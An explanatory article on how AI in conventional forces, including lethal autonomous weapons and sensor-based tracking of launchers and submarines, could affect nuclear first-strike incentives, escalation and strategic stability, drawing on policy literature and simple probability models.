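# Lethal autonomous weapons and nuclear strategic stability

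## What are lethal autonomous weapons, and what is nuclear strategic stability?

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The first term comes from debates about conventional (non-nuclear) warfare and the second from the theory of nuclear deterrence. The two subjects are connected because armed forces are putting AI into drones, sensors, targeting software and command systems meant for conventional war. These uses may make a state more or less likely to use nuclear weapons, even if no AI controls a nuclear weapon. Such an effect is called a nuclear spillover. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) observed that a fast-growing literature on the technology, law and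 ethics of autonomous weapons contained comparatively little on their effect on stability.

### Lethal autonomous weapons

These weapons are defined by their function, not their appearance. The US military's definition covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that this includes systems a supervisor can override, as long as they need no further input to attack.

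States took much longer to agree on a common description. In September 2026 a group of governmental experts, meeting under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, adopted one by consensus. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group's chair told delegates, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. A weapon therefore still fits the description if an operator tells it to look for a certain class of target, since the system determines which objects in that class to attack. The description creates no treaty obligations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation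 despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding that it would be binding.

It is also unclear which parts of a system count as the weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same expert group, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of parts, while the final version refers only to parts "operating together". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that this may cover much looser arrangements. In a military network, one sensor may pick up a candidate target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third element may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon just because it can feed data to one.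 Such a broad definition is awkward for lawyers but fits the nuclear problem fairly well, since a network that locates a missile launcher may worry the launcher's owner more than the munition that would hit it.

Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot finds the target and decides whether to fire. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomy does not require AI. A weapon can act alone by following preset rules. A system can also use AI without being autonomous, if the AI only helps a human operator. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, a guide from the UN disarmament office, gives the example of a vision system that highlights notable objects on a screen but cannot respond to them.

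Navies and armies have for decades operated automatic defences, which fall between remotely piloted drones and fully autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer describe them as systems, either stationary or fixed to ships and trailers, that fire at incoming missiles or mortar shells. These systems repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, in comparatively structured surroundings. Altmann and Sauer call a weapon autonomous if it operates for an extended period in an open and changing environment, against targets that may include vehicles with people inside. They concede that many real systems fall into a grey area. Some "automatic" defences also fire back at the source of incoming fire, so they are hard to call purely defensive. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer wrote that autonomous weapons in their sense were not yet operational. By September 2026, countries were already developing and using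 weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Another way to sort these weapons is by the position of the human. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, sets out a scheme from the campaign group Human Rights Watch:

- With a human *in the loop*, a person selects the target and orders the attack.
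- With a human *on the loop*, the machine selects and attacks, but a supervisor can override it.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the machine selects and attacks with no supervisor able to intervene.

The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships shows why the middle arrangement can be weaker than it sounds. It is a last defence against anti-ship missiles, and the ship could be lost while the gun waited for a sailor's approval, so crews can set it to acquire and engage missiles automatically. A supervisor may be present but have no time to intervene usefully. Leys also mentions the American CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that lies underwater until it detects the sonar signature of an enemy ship, so the human decision may come long before the attack.

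The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, dislikes the loop scheme because it focuses on the computer rather than on how people and computers divide the work. A single system may navigate alone but ask permission to fire, and that division may change halfway through a mission. US policy partly reflects this view. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than human approval of each shot. It also requires autonomous weapons to pass a senior review, but exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Firing without a human decision is an old and fairly routine practice in missile defence, but the prospect of giving the same freedom to weapons that travel, search and attack is newer. Armed forces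 want such weapons partly because they need no radio link for an enemy to jam and lose no time waiting for a distant operator's command.

### Strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have this capability, and both know it, neither has much reason to strike first because it can expect devastation in return. Counterforce strikes are attacks on an enemy's military forces, here mainly its nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. They threaten deterrence because a sufficiently effective strike would leave the victim with little to retaliate with. Whether AI could enable conventional forces to carry out such a strike is a large, separate question.

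Missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, are the standard Cold War example of a destabilising weapon. One such missile could threaten several enemy missiles on the ground, which increased the advantage of striking first. Altmann and Sauer recall that these missiles sharply increased the fear of a first strike, and with it the pressure to launch on warning. Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy warheads land, some 10 to 30 minutes later. This protects a vulnerable force from destruction on the ground, but it leaves leaders only minutes to find out whether the warning is real.

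Stability also depends on the slower build-up of weapons. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, distinguished *arms-race stability* from *crisis stability*. An arms race is unstable if one side's deployment tends to provoke a deployment by the other, which provokes a still larger one by the first. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike quickly during a confrontation, before there is time to gather reliable information and weigh the options. An arms race may produce a weapon that makes the next crisis more dangerous, and fear of a crisis may drive the next round of building. Altmann and Sauer cite nuclear submarines as an example of weapons built out of such fear.

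This kind of arms-race logic already applies to autonomous weapons. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber defence. He added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete. A government can sincerely hold this position and still end up building a weapon it would prefer no country had.

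### The fear of being struck first

According to the classic explanation, a government that does not want nuclear war might consider starting one because it fears its rival is about to. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem at RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) analysed how a modest initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other side fears. He wanted to know whether two rational players who both understand this predicament could still fall victim to it.

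A much simpler calculation than Schelling's shows the core of the problem. Take a government that must either strike now or wait. Let *F* be the cost it expects to bear if it strikes first, including whatever retaliation follows, and let *S* be the larger cost if its enemy strikes first. Let *p* be the chance, as the government sees it, that the enemy will attack if it waits. Suppose that if no attack comes, waiting costs nothing. Then the expected cost of waiting is *pS*, and striking looks better when

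*pS* > *F*, that is, when *p* > *F*/*S*.

If *F* is 60 and *S* is 100, a first strike looks like the lesser evil only when the government puts the chance of an attack above a threshold of 0.6. If a new technology let it destroy more of the enemy's missiles on the ground, retaliation would be weaker. If *F* fell to 30 as a result, the threshold would drop to 0.3. A government that puts the chance of attack at 0.4 would wait in the first case (an expected loss of 40 from waiting against 60 from striking) and strike in the second (40 against 30), even though its beliefs about the enemy are the same. When the enemy has a secure second-strike capability, *F* is nearly as large as *S*. If *F* were 95, even a government 90 percent sure of an attack would do better to wait.

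Fear of attack can become reciprocal when each side can work through the other's calculation. Suppose each side will strike first if it puts the chance of being attacked above 0.3, and each currently puts it at 0.2. Neither strikes. Then a false radar signal raises one government's estimate to 0.28. Its rival may infer that this government is close to striking and raise its own estimate, which gives the first government a better reason to be afraid than the radar signal did. The same false signal is far less dangerous if both thresholds are 0.6, because both estimates could rise much further before either side struck.

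All these numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The model also leaves out most of what leaders would think about. It has no third option, such as putting forces on alert or telephoning the other side, and it treats the outcome of a first strike as known in advance, when a leader would worry that the strike might fail. It assumes that peace follows if the attack does not come, although a government that is losing a conventional war may lose a great deal by waiting. It omits moral restraint, allies and everyone else's losses. The model is useful for asking which quantity a given technology would change, and in which direction, but not for estimating the probability of nuclear war.

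AI in conventional forces could plausibly move the quantities in either direction. Better tracking of missile launchers might lower *F* for the side doing the tracking, and confusing signals in a fast-moving battle might raise *p*. But in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new technology and stability, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note that AI might also help leaders distinguish real signals from noise, and that space surveillance can give them more time to decide. Both would tend to limit unfounded fears. The roundtable's contributors are nevertheless pessimistic about the short to medium term.

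Schelling's own remedy was to design nuclear forces that could survive an attack. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, his article for an air force magazine, argued that such forces would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The threshold model describes a choice, but nuclear war can also begin without one. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, divide escalation into the usual three kinds.

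Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. A government may strike because it thinks an attack is imminent, as in the model, or because it hopes to halt a conventional offensive it cannot stop by other means. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not expect to cross the other side's threshold, for example when a conventional air strike happens to damage a rival's nuclear deterrent. Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised action, such as a response to a malfunctioning early-warning system or an attack that no commander ordered.

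A real crisis could involve both accident and deliberate choice. An autonomous drone might accidentally attack a radar station outside its assigned area. The other side might then mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and deliberately fire first.

The threshold for using nuclear weapons also varies between states. China has declared that it will not use them first, while Russia and the United States reserve the option of using them in response to some non-nuclear threats. Geography matters too. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile from one would reach the other quickly and leave little time for a decision, although the risk of fallout on its own territory might also restrain the attacker. The same mistake by an autonomous weapon could therefore have little consequence in one confrontation and be very dangerous in another.

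### Where AI can enter

Chernavskikh and Palayer identify three places where military AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. The first is nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state considers, orders and prevents nuclear use. AI might help to detect an incoming attack or choose targets. The second is the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. The third, and the main concern here, is conventional forces. This category includes lethal autonomous weapons and many systems that are not weapons, such as decision-support software, which organises information, predicts events or recommends actions to a human commander.

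AI in conventional forces can affect nuclear decisions because conventional and nuclear forces often share bases, vehicles, sensors or command systems, a condition known as entanglement. For example, US early-warning satellites are used to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An attacker could intend an AI-assisted cyberattack on such a satellite as a purely conventional operation, but the satellite's owner could mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

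Governments have also promised more about some of the three places than others. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise and still let AI influence the battle, the warnings and the advice that inform those humans' decisions.

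## Can AI help conventional forces find and destroy nuclear weapons?

If conventional forces could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would lose its second-strike capability before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. States guard against this by hardening their weapons or hiding them. Missile silos are in known places, so their owners rely on thick concrete or on firing before the attack lands. AI adds little to the search for silos. Non-governmental organisations found China's new ones in commercial satellite images, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. Missiles on submarines depend on hiding, as do the missiles that Russia and China can send out along their roads on large trucks. AI could help more with finding these, because the search involves sorting through an enormous amount of sensor data.

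### Hunting a missile launcher

An attack on a mobile launcher has six steps: detecting the vehicle, identifying it, tracking it, passing its location to a weapon, striking it and confirming the result.

Satellites with ordinary cameras can detect vehicles only in daylight and under fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 percent of all hours over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, and it has become much cheaper. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 military radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE has since built small ones for $5–10 million each. Each small satellite scans only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the larger ones would, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch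 the Earth's surface more or less continuously. Human analysts could not look through that many images, so software would have to examine most of them. Drones can watch from much closer, but not over a hostile country in peacetime, and in a war they must get past its air defences.

Launchers are hard to identify reliably because they are so rare among other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher. Disguise makes identification even harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile truck that looked from the outside like a common semi-truck, and no one could have told the two apart in even the sharpest satellite image.

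Recognition software can also fail without warning. An experimental US Air Force program learned to recognise a missile from sensor data taken at an oblique angle. In a 2021 test on data showing several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, against its own estimate of 90 percent. AI has improved so much since then that the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to a system built today. But a defender can still keep its best disguises out of peacetime exercises, so the attacker's software cannot train on them.

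Tracking a mobile launcher depends on how often sensors observe it. A fleet of 21 commercial SkySat imaging satellites passes over a given place about six times a day. In the four hours between passes, a launcher driving at 60 km/h could travel 240 km. The operator plans to reach 30 passes a day, which would cut the distance to 48 km. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how drones and algorithms that rapidly combine data from many sensors might close the remaining gaps and follow a launcher almost in real time. The crew can try to break the track by stopping under a bridge, in a tunnel or beneath netting. The attacker must then work out which of the vehicles that later drive away is the launcher.

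Then the attacker has to get the location to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to reach their targets, and cruise missiles take hours. In 20 minutes a launcher moving at 60 km/h can travel 20 km. On open ground it could be anywhere in a circle with that radius, whose area is

π × 20² ≈ 1,260 square kilometres.

The area grows with the square of the delay, from about 79 square kilometres after 5 minutes to about 5,000 square kilometres after 40 minutes.

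An attacker with nuclear weapons could try to destroy everything in the circle. If each warhead destroyed any launcher within 3 km, covering the circle would take at least 45 warheads. If the launcher had to stay on a single road, about seven would cover the 40 km where it could be. These rough figures are consistent with Fetter and Sankaran's estimate of up to a dozen warheads per launcher on one road and several dozen if it can use several roads or leave them. If a conventional warhead had to land within 50 metres of the launcher to destroy it, covering the same circle would take at least 160,000 warheads. Conventional forces therefore need to know where the launcher is at the moment of impact, because they cannot make up for an outdated location with more firepower.

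Lethal autonomous weapons would help most at this point. A drone that can both find and attack a launcher does not need to hand the target over to a distant missile. One drone flying at 120 km/h and scanning a strip 2 km wide would take more than five hours to search the circle once. Twenty drones would take about 16 minutes, although the launcher would keep moving during the search. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer expected future combat drones to be faster, stealthier and less dependent on human control than the slow, propeller-driven Reaper. They also described a 2016 American test in which 103 very small drones flew as a swarm and adapted their formation together.

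A swarm still has to reach the right part of a large, defended country. Fetter and Sankaran think cyberattacks on radars could help open a path, but in 2024 they judged the drones designed for such deep missions to be at an early experimental stage. CSIS adds that an attacker must control the air for its aircraft or drones to wait over an area until a launcher appears, and the United States could not count on that control in a war with China.

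The last step is to confirm that the strike destroyed its target. A drone's camera may show a burning truck, but the attacker still needs to know whether it was a launcher or a decoy. If the attacker learns of a miss quickly enough, it can try again before the crew fires.

The best recent evidence comes from Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 mobile launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles, and later waves contained only tens. CSIS considers this a closer model for an attack on nuclear forces than the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraqi launchers. But Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling drones into the country, so AI alone cannot explain the result. Although the campaign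 was a large success against conventional missiles, by Israel's own count two thirds of the launchers survived, which would have been disastrous if they had carried nuclear weapons.

American forces also need to hide missile launchers from an adversary. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) treats it as an open question whether new US Army and Marine Corps launchers can survive Chinese surveillance. These launchers carry conventional missiles, but the methods for finding them would be much the same as for nuclear launchers.

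### The chance that none survives

An attacker that wants to escape nuclear retaliation has to destroy all, or nearly all, of its enemy's nuclear launchers. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all *n* launchers is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36 percent for 20 launchers and about 0.6 percent for 100. On average, five of the 100 would survive.

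A 0.95 probability of destroying each launcher is also very hard to achieve. If an attack has five stages, ending with the strike, each must work about 99 percent of the time to reach 95 percent overall. If each works 90 percent of the time, the attacker destroys only 59 percent of the launchers it targets. The table shows how the chance of destroying the whole force changes with the assumptions.

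| Assumption | 20 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on each, 95% success, independent | 36% | 0.6% |
| Same, but each of five stages works 90% of the time | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 95% success, and a second independent attack on any survivor | 95% | 78% |
| 95% chance that every attack works, 5% chance that every attack fails | 95% | 95% |

These cases are invented, but they show what an attacker would gain from fast confirmation. A second attempt raises the chance of destroying all 100 launchers from under 1 percent to 78 percent. This works only if the drones stay in the area, the attacker can reliably recognise a miss, and the surviving crews have not yet fired. The second attempt must also be independent of the first. If the first failed because the launcher was in a tunnel, the second will probably fail too.

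The last row shows what happens when failures are correlated. Every launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but the attacker now destroys either all of them or none. AI makes this outcome more likely because the same software may choose every target, so camouflage that defeats the software at one launcher may defeat it at all of them. The Patriot missile defence system had a similar problem in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi missiles broke up as they came down, the debris confused Patriot's tracking software, and the system needed eleven software modifications before it worked against them. An attacker in a nuclear crisis would have no time to make such changes. Correlation also means that the defender gains less from adding launchers of the same type, since they might all share one weakness, and more from having different kinds of weapon.

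Decoys use up the attacker's weapons. Suppose 20 launchers move among 80 perfect decoys. An attacker with enough weapons for all 100 objects still has a 36 percent chance of destroying every launcher, but it needs five times as many weapons. If it can attack only 50 objects, that chance falls below one in a million. Fetter and Sankaran think a defender could also deploy hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for each real one fairly cheaply, and use generative AI to make the false signals hard to tell from real traffic.

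Roads help the attacker by shrinking the area it has to search and giving drones obvious places to watch. A road network with many junctions is much harder to search, because each junction multiplies the routes a launcher might have taken since the last sighting.

### Hunting a submarine

The same six steps apply at sea, but physics makes them much harder for the attacker. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and modern submarines make very little noise compared with ships and the ocean itself. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who has written on AI and nuclear deterrence, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear submarines have such difficulty detecting each other that they sometimes collide.

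AI could help detect and identify targets by filtering out background noise and combining weak signals. A faint sound may be uninformative until software matches it with a magnetic disturbance and a report that a submarine has left port. Horowitz cites Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort to collect ocean data and train software to track targets better than people can.

Better software can't find a submarine unless sensors pick up a signal from it. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a well-shielded missile submarine from a few hundred metres. Because the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive extends that range only tenfold, to a few kilometres. Natural changes in the Earth's field are also far larger than the signal.

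Fetter and Sankaran compare this range with the almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean that American missile submarines can patrol while staying within missile range of targets in Russia. If a sensor can detect a submarine 5 km away, an aerial drone flying at 120 km/h would scan a strip 10 km wide, or 28,800 square kilometres a day. Scanning the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 of these drones in constant operation, or about 100,000 underwater drones moving at 12 km/h. Even then, a submarine moving at 5 knots could travel more than 200 km between scans. Continuous coverage would require millions of floating sensors.

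Once a drone has found a submarine, it has to keep up. Most underwater drones run on batteries and have limited endurance, while a nuclear-powered missile submarine can stay submerged for months. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that only a nuclear-powered drone could match the submarine's speed and endurance. The drone must also report what it has found, but radio barely works underwater and a sound signal may reveal the drone. The submarine might therefore have moved by the time a weapon arrives, just as a target on land might.

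Submarines are easier to find at chokepoints, the narrow areas they must pass through. Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The US Navy was fairly good at tracking them from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly for this reason and partly because they were noisy. An array of modern sensors in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, might do the same with quieter submarines, but Horowitz doubts that AI alone would make this practical. British and Chinese submarines must use known chokepoints, but watching them would still take a very large number of sensors and better batteries and electronics. American submarines do not depend on chokepoints because they have direct access to two oceans. The defender can also sabotage sensors, release decoys that imitate a submarine's sound or magnetic field, or keep its submarines in protected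 waters near home.

The final two steps are demanding because a single missile submarine can carry up to about 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. One surviving submarine could destroy many of the attacker's cities, so the attacker would want to sink every submarine at almost the same moment and know at once that it had succeeded.

A newer claim is that satellites will make the ocean transparent. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of satellites, some using radar, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and others using laser pulses to detect submarines down to 200 metres. Fetter and Sankaran are sceptical about the radar. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. But a submarine moving at 5 knots at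 a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves, and a missile submarine on patrol has good reason to go slowly. The laser method does not depend on movement, but Pimpale acknowledges that it needs clear weather. Pimpale also accepts that satellites could reveal a submarine only temporarily and that underwater drones would then have to follow it, so the proposal still faces the problems of endurance and communication.

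### Would a large lead in AI be enough?

Pimpale's main argument is that nobody has been able to carry out a disarming strike because the necessary satellites, missiles and interceptors cost too much. If AI did most of the design, engineering and paperwork, the leading country could build them for perhaps a tenth of the price by the mid-2030s. If an enemy missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender has to spend far more than the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the enemy's costs stayed the same, the advantage would shift to the defender. The leading country's first strike could also be less thorough, because its interceptors would stop some of the surviving missiles.

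Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies support a smaller saving. Research and development accounts for 28–48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales for another 21–22 percent. If AI eliminated both, the companies would still have to pay for production, which accounts for 31–51 percent, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would require production to become roughly 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale thinks much of this is possible, because components often cost far more than their materials. A satellite's star tracker, which measures its orientation, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Such savings are plausible for some components, but the forecast depends on changes in factories and testing as well as on AI.

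Most specialists are more doubtful. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, introduces a set of studies on whether satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum sensors could undermine nuclear retaliation. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which two rivals both have a second-strike capability. Glaser concludes that American prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war by undermining retaliation are "poor and declining". Retaliation had several advantages during the Cold War. States could build very large numbers of warheads, hide submarines and harden silos fairly easily, and missile defences did not work well against an enemy who adapted to them. A few dozen surviving warheads could also do catastrophic damage, so an attacker gained little by destroying most of a large arsenal.

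Glaser and Pimpale differ most over whether the defender will have time to adapt. Glaser imagines the defender answering each improvement in tracking with a new countermeasure, while Pimpale imagines one side moving so far ahead that the other can no longer afford to respond. That lead would have to last for the years it takes to build and test the new forces, during which the rival could expand its arsenal, steal the technology or develop its own. Winter-Levy allows that a sudden breakthrough might open a temporary window for attack. The Cold War offers some reassurance, since the United States did not attack during the years when it tracked Soviet submarines well, though it also had other Soviet weapons to worry about.

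Horowitz's doubts are more practical. Many things could go wrong in a simultaneous strike on launchers spread across a large country, especially if the defender expected it, and a cautious attacker would probably hesitate. Horowitz also concedes that the risk would grow if AI, batteries, communications and fast weapons all improved more quickly than most experts assume. AI has advanced very quickly since Fetter and Sankaran wrote, which weakens their points about recognition software more than those about distance, cloud and seawater.

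Current evidence suggests that conventional forces using AI could not carry out a fully disarming strike against the United States or Russia, but it does not rule out a strike that destroys a large part of a smaller or less well-hidden nuclear force.

### Why the fear matters even if it is mistaken

A government acts on its own estimate of whether its weapons would survive, and the first-strike threshold described earlier depends on what it believes it could destroy, whether or not it is right. Horowitz worries about an early period in which armed forces trust AI too much and take risks in a crisis because they think they have a surveillance advantage. The Air Force program that reported 90 percent accuracy but was right only 25 percent of the time is a small example of how such misplaced trust could arise.

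Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. But Chinese leaders cannot rely on a president's skepticism. They do not know how well the American system works, and the United States has good reason not to tell them. An honest demonstration would show China which weaknesses in its own forces to fix, and Chinese leaders would find it hard to believe a statement that the system does not work.

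A government that fears an attack may disperse its launchers and send its submarines to sea. Its forces are safer once they have dispersed, but satellites can detect the preparations. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an enemy who believed war was imminent might then strike quickly, before the weapons left their bases. The enemy's surveillance would only have to show that a launcher was about to leave, even if it couldn't track the launcher through the countryside afterward.

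Fear can also change government policy long before a crisis. Pimpale expects that governments that doubt their deterrent will expand their arsenals, shorten the time allowed for decisions and threaten their rivals' satellites and AI industries, even if nobody ever builds the full set of weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, extend this argument to AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. If states expected such a system to let its owner dominate everyone else, they would have a motive to go to war to stop a rival from obtaining it.

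States with small arsenals have more reason to worry. If an attacker has the same 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, it is about 60 times as likely to destroy all of a force of 20 as all of a force of 100. A small force may also have fewer bases and fewer kinds of weapon, so one failure could affect all of it. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that may feel highly vulnerable and so be more tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces. Britain deploys its nuclear weapons only on submarines. China normally keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol, so the sea-based part of its deterrent depends on whether an enemy can find that one boat. The boat is much noisier than its American and Russian counterparts, and from protected waters near China its missiles cannot reach most of the United States.

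### How much of China's build-up does this explain?

CSIS reports that China is building 350 new missile silos, to be ready by the 2030s. Specialists have proposed several reasons for the expansion, including a desire for great-power status and an ambition to overtake the United States. China may also be expanding because it fears for the survival of its retaliatory force.

There is good evidence that Chinese strategists have this fear. CSIS finds in their writings a consistent wish for forces that could absorb a full nuclear attack and still retaliate, as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first requires. Chinese strategists have also expressed growing concern about American non-nuclear weapons. Fetter and Sankaran record that in 2022 Russia and China jointly objected to American plans to combine global missile defence with precise non-nuclear weapons capable of "disarming strikes".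 This is almost exactly the worry about conventional counterforce discussed here, although the objection was not about AI.

The silos fit this explanation imperfectly, because they protect missiles poorly against an attack. CSIS used a model that Wu Riqiang developed in 2020 to estimate how many Chinese missiles would survive an American nuclear first strike. None of the silo-based missiles China had in 2025 would survive. If China filled its new silos by 2035, two or three of the silo-based missiles would. Mobile missiles would do better if China had already put them on high alert, but in the 2030s at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These estimates depend on assumptions about American accuracy and surveillance, and they do not cover attacks with AI-guided conventional weapons.

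Silos still make some sense because they force an attacker to use more warheads. CSIS assumes that the United States would have to hold half of its deployed warheads in reserve for Russia, and calculates that a strike on China would then use up too many of the rest. China can also build silos faster than it can develop quieter submarines. It may have chosen silos both as a temporary remedy for a real weakness and for the status and bargaining power of a larger arsenal.

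Worry about whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack probably contributed to China's build-up. The case for AI as a separate cause is much weaker. AI-assisted tracking could threaten China's mobile missiles, and silos would be a reasonable hedge because they do not depend on hiding. But accurate American nuclear weapons, missile defence and conventional precision weapons gave China reasons to expand its arsenal even without AI.

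## Could a conventional strike be mistaken for an attack on nuclear forces?

A country can damage a rival's nuclear forces without meaning to. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace developed the standard account of how this might lead to nuclear war. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he argued that American, Russian and Chinese command systems are vulnerable, and that a strike on an early-warning system, or even an attempt at cyber-espionage against one, could set off an escalation that neither side wanted.

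In a conventional war, each side has good reason to disable the other's surveillance and communications, and some of the satellites, radars and transmitters it would attack also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls strikes on these shared systems "incidental attacks". Their purpose is entirely conventional, but they weaken the enemy's nuclear command system, and the enemy has to guess why they were made. Acton thinks the danger is growing, partly because the United States has saved money since the Cold War by keeping fewer backups in its nuclear command system.

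### Satellites, missile launchers and bombers

In a war in the Pacific, China might attack American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, point out that Washington could see this as an attempt to disable the defences that protect the US homeland against a small nuclear strike, and wrongly conclude that one was coming. American plans for nuclear war also include destroying enemy launchers to limit the damage, which requires good sensors. Even if the US government expected no nuclear strike, it might think it had to destroy the launchers soon, before failing sensors took away that option.

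How alarming such an attack is depends on what the victim already believes. Suppose a government puts the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 1 percent, and then loses a radar. It thinks an enemy about to launch would destroy the radar first nine times out of ten, while an enemy fighting a purely conventional war would do so one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, its new estimate is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8 percent.

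If the government had started at 20 percent, the same loss would raise its estimate to 69 percent. If conventional attackers hit radars six times out of ten, the estimate would rise only from 1 to 1.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and a real government would check its other sensors before doing anything. But the example shows why a strike that causes little alarm in one war could be very dangerous in another.

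An attacker could also hit a nuclear weapon, such as one of Russia's Iskander missiles, because it looks like a conventional one. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues note in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that Russia has fired conventional Iskanders throughout its war in Ukraine, and their accompanying table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), lists 156 launchers and about 130 nuclear warheads for them. Russia is thought to store the warheads separately from the launchers, so a Ukrainian drone that destroys an Iskander today is unlikely to destroy a nuclear weapon. In a worse crisis, Russia could quickly bring the two together, and an attacker might not notice. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2020) judged that confusion about whether a weapon is nuclear is probably more dangerous before launch than in flight, though confusion in flight has had more attention.

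Bombers pose a similar problem. Russia's two types of heavy bomber, the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160, carry both conventional and nuclear cruise missiles. In a war with the United States, Russia might put nuclear-armed bombers in the air to protect them from attack on the ground. Acton and colleagues describe how American forces might then shoot them down, mistaking them for bombers on a conventional raid.

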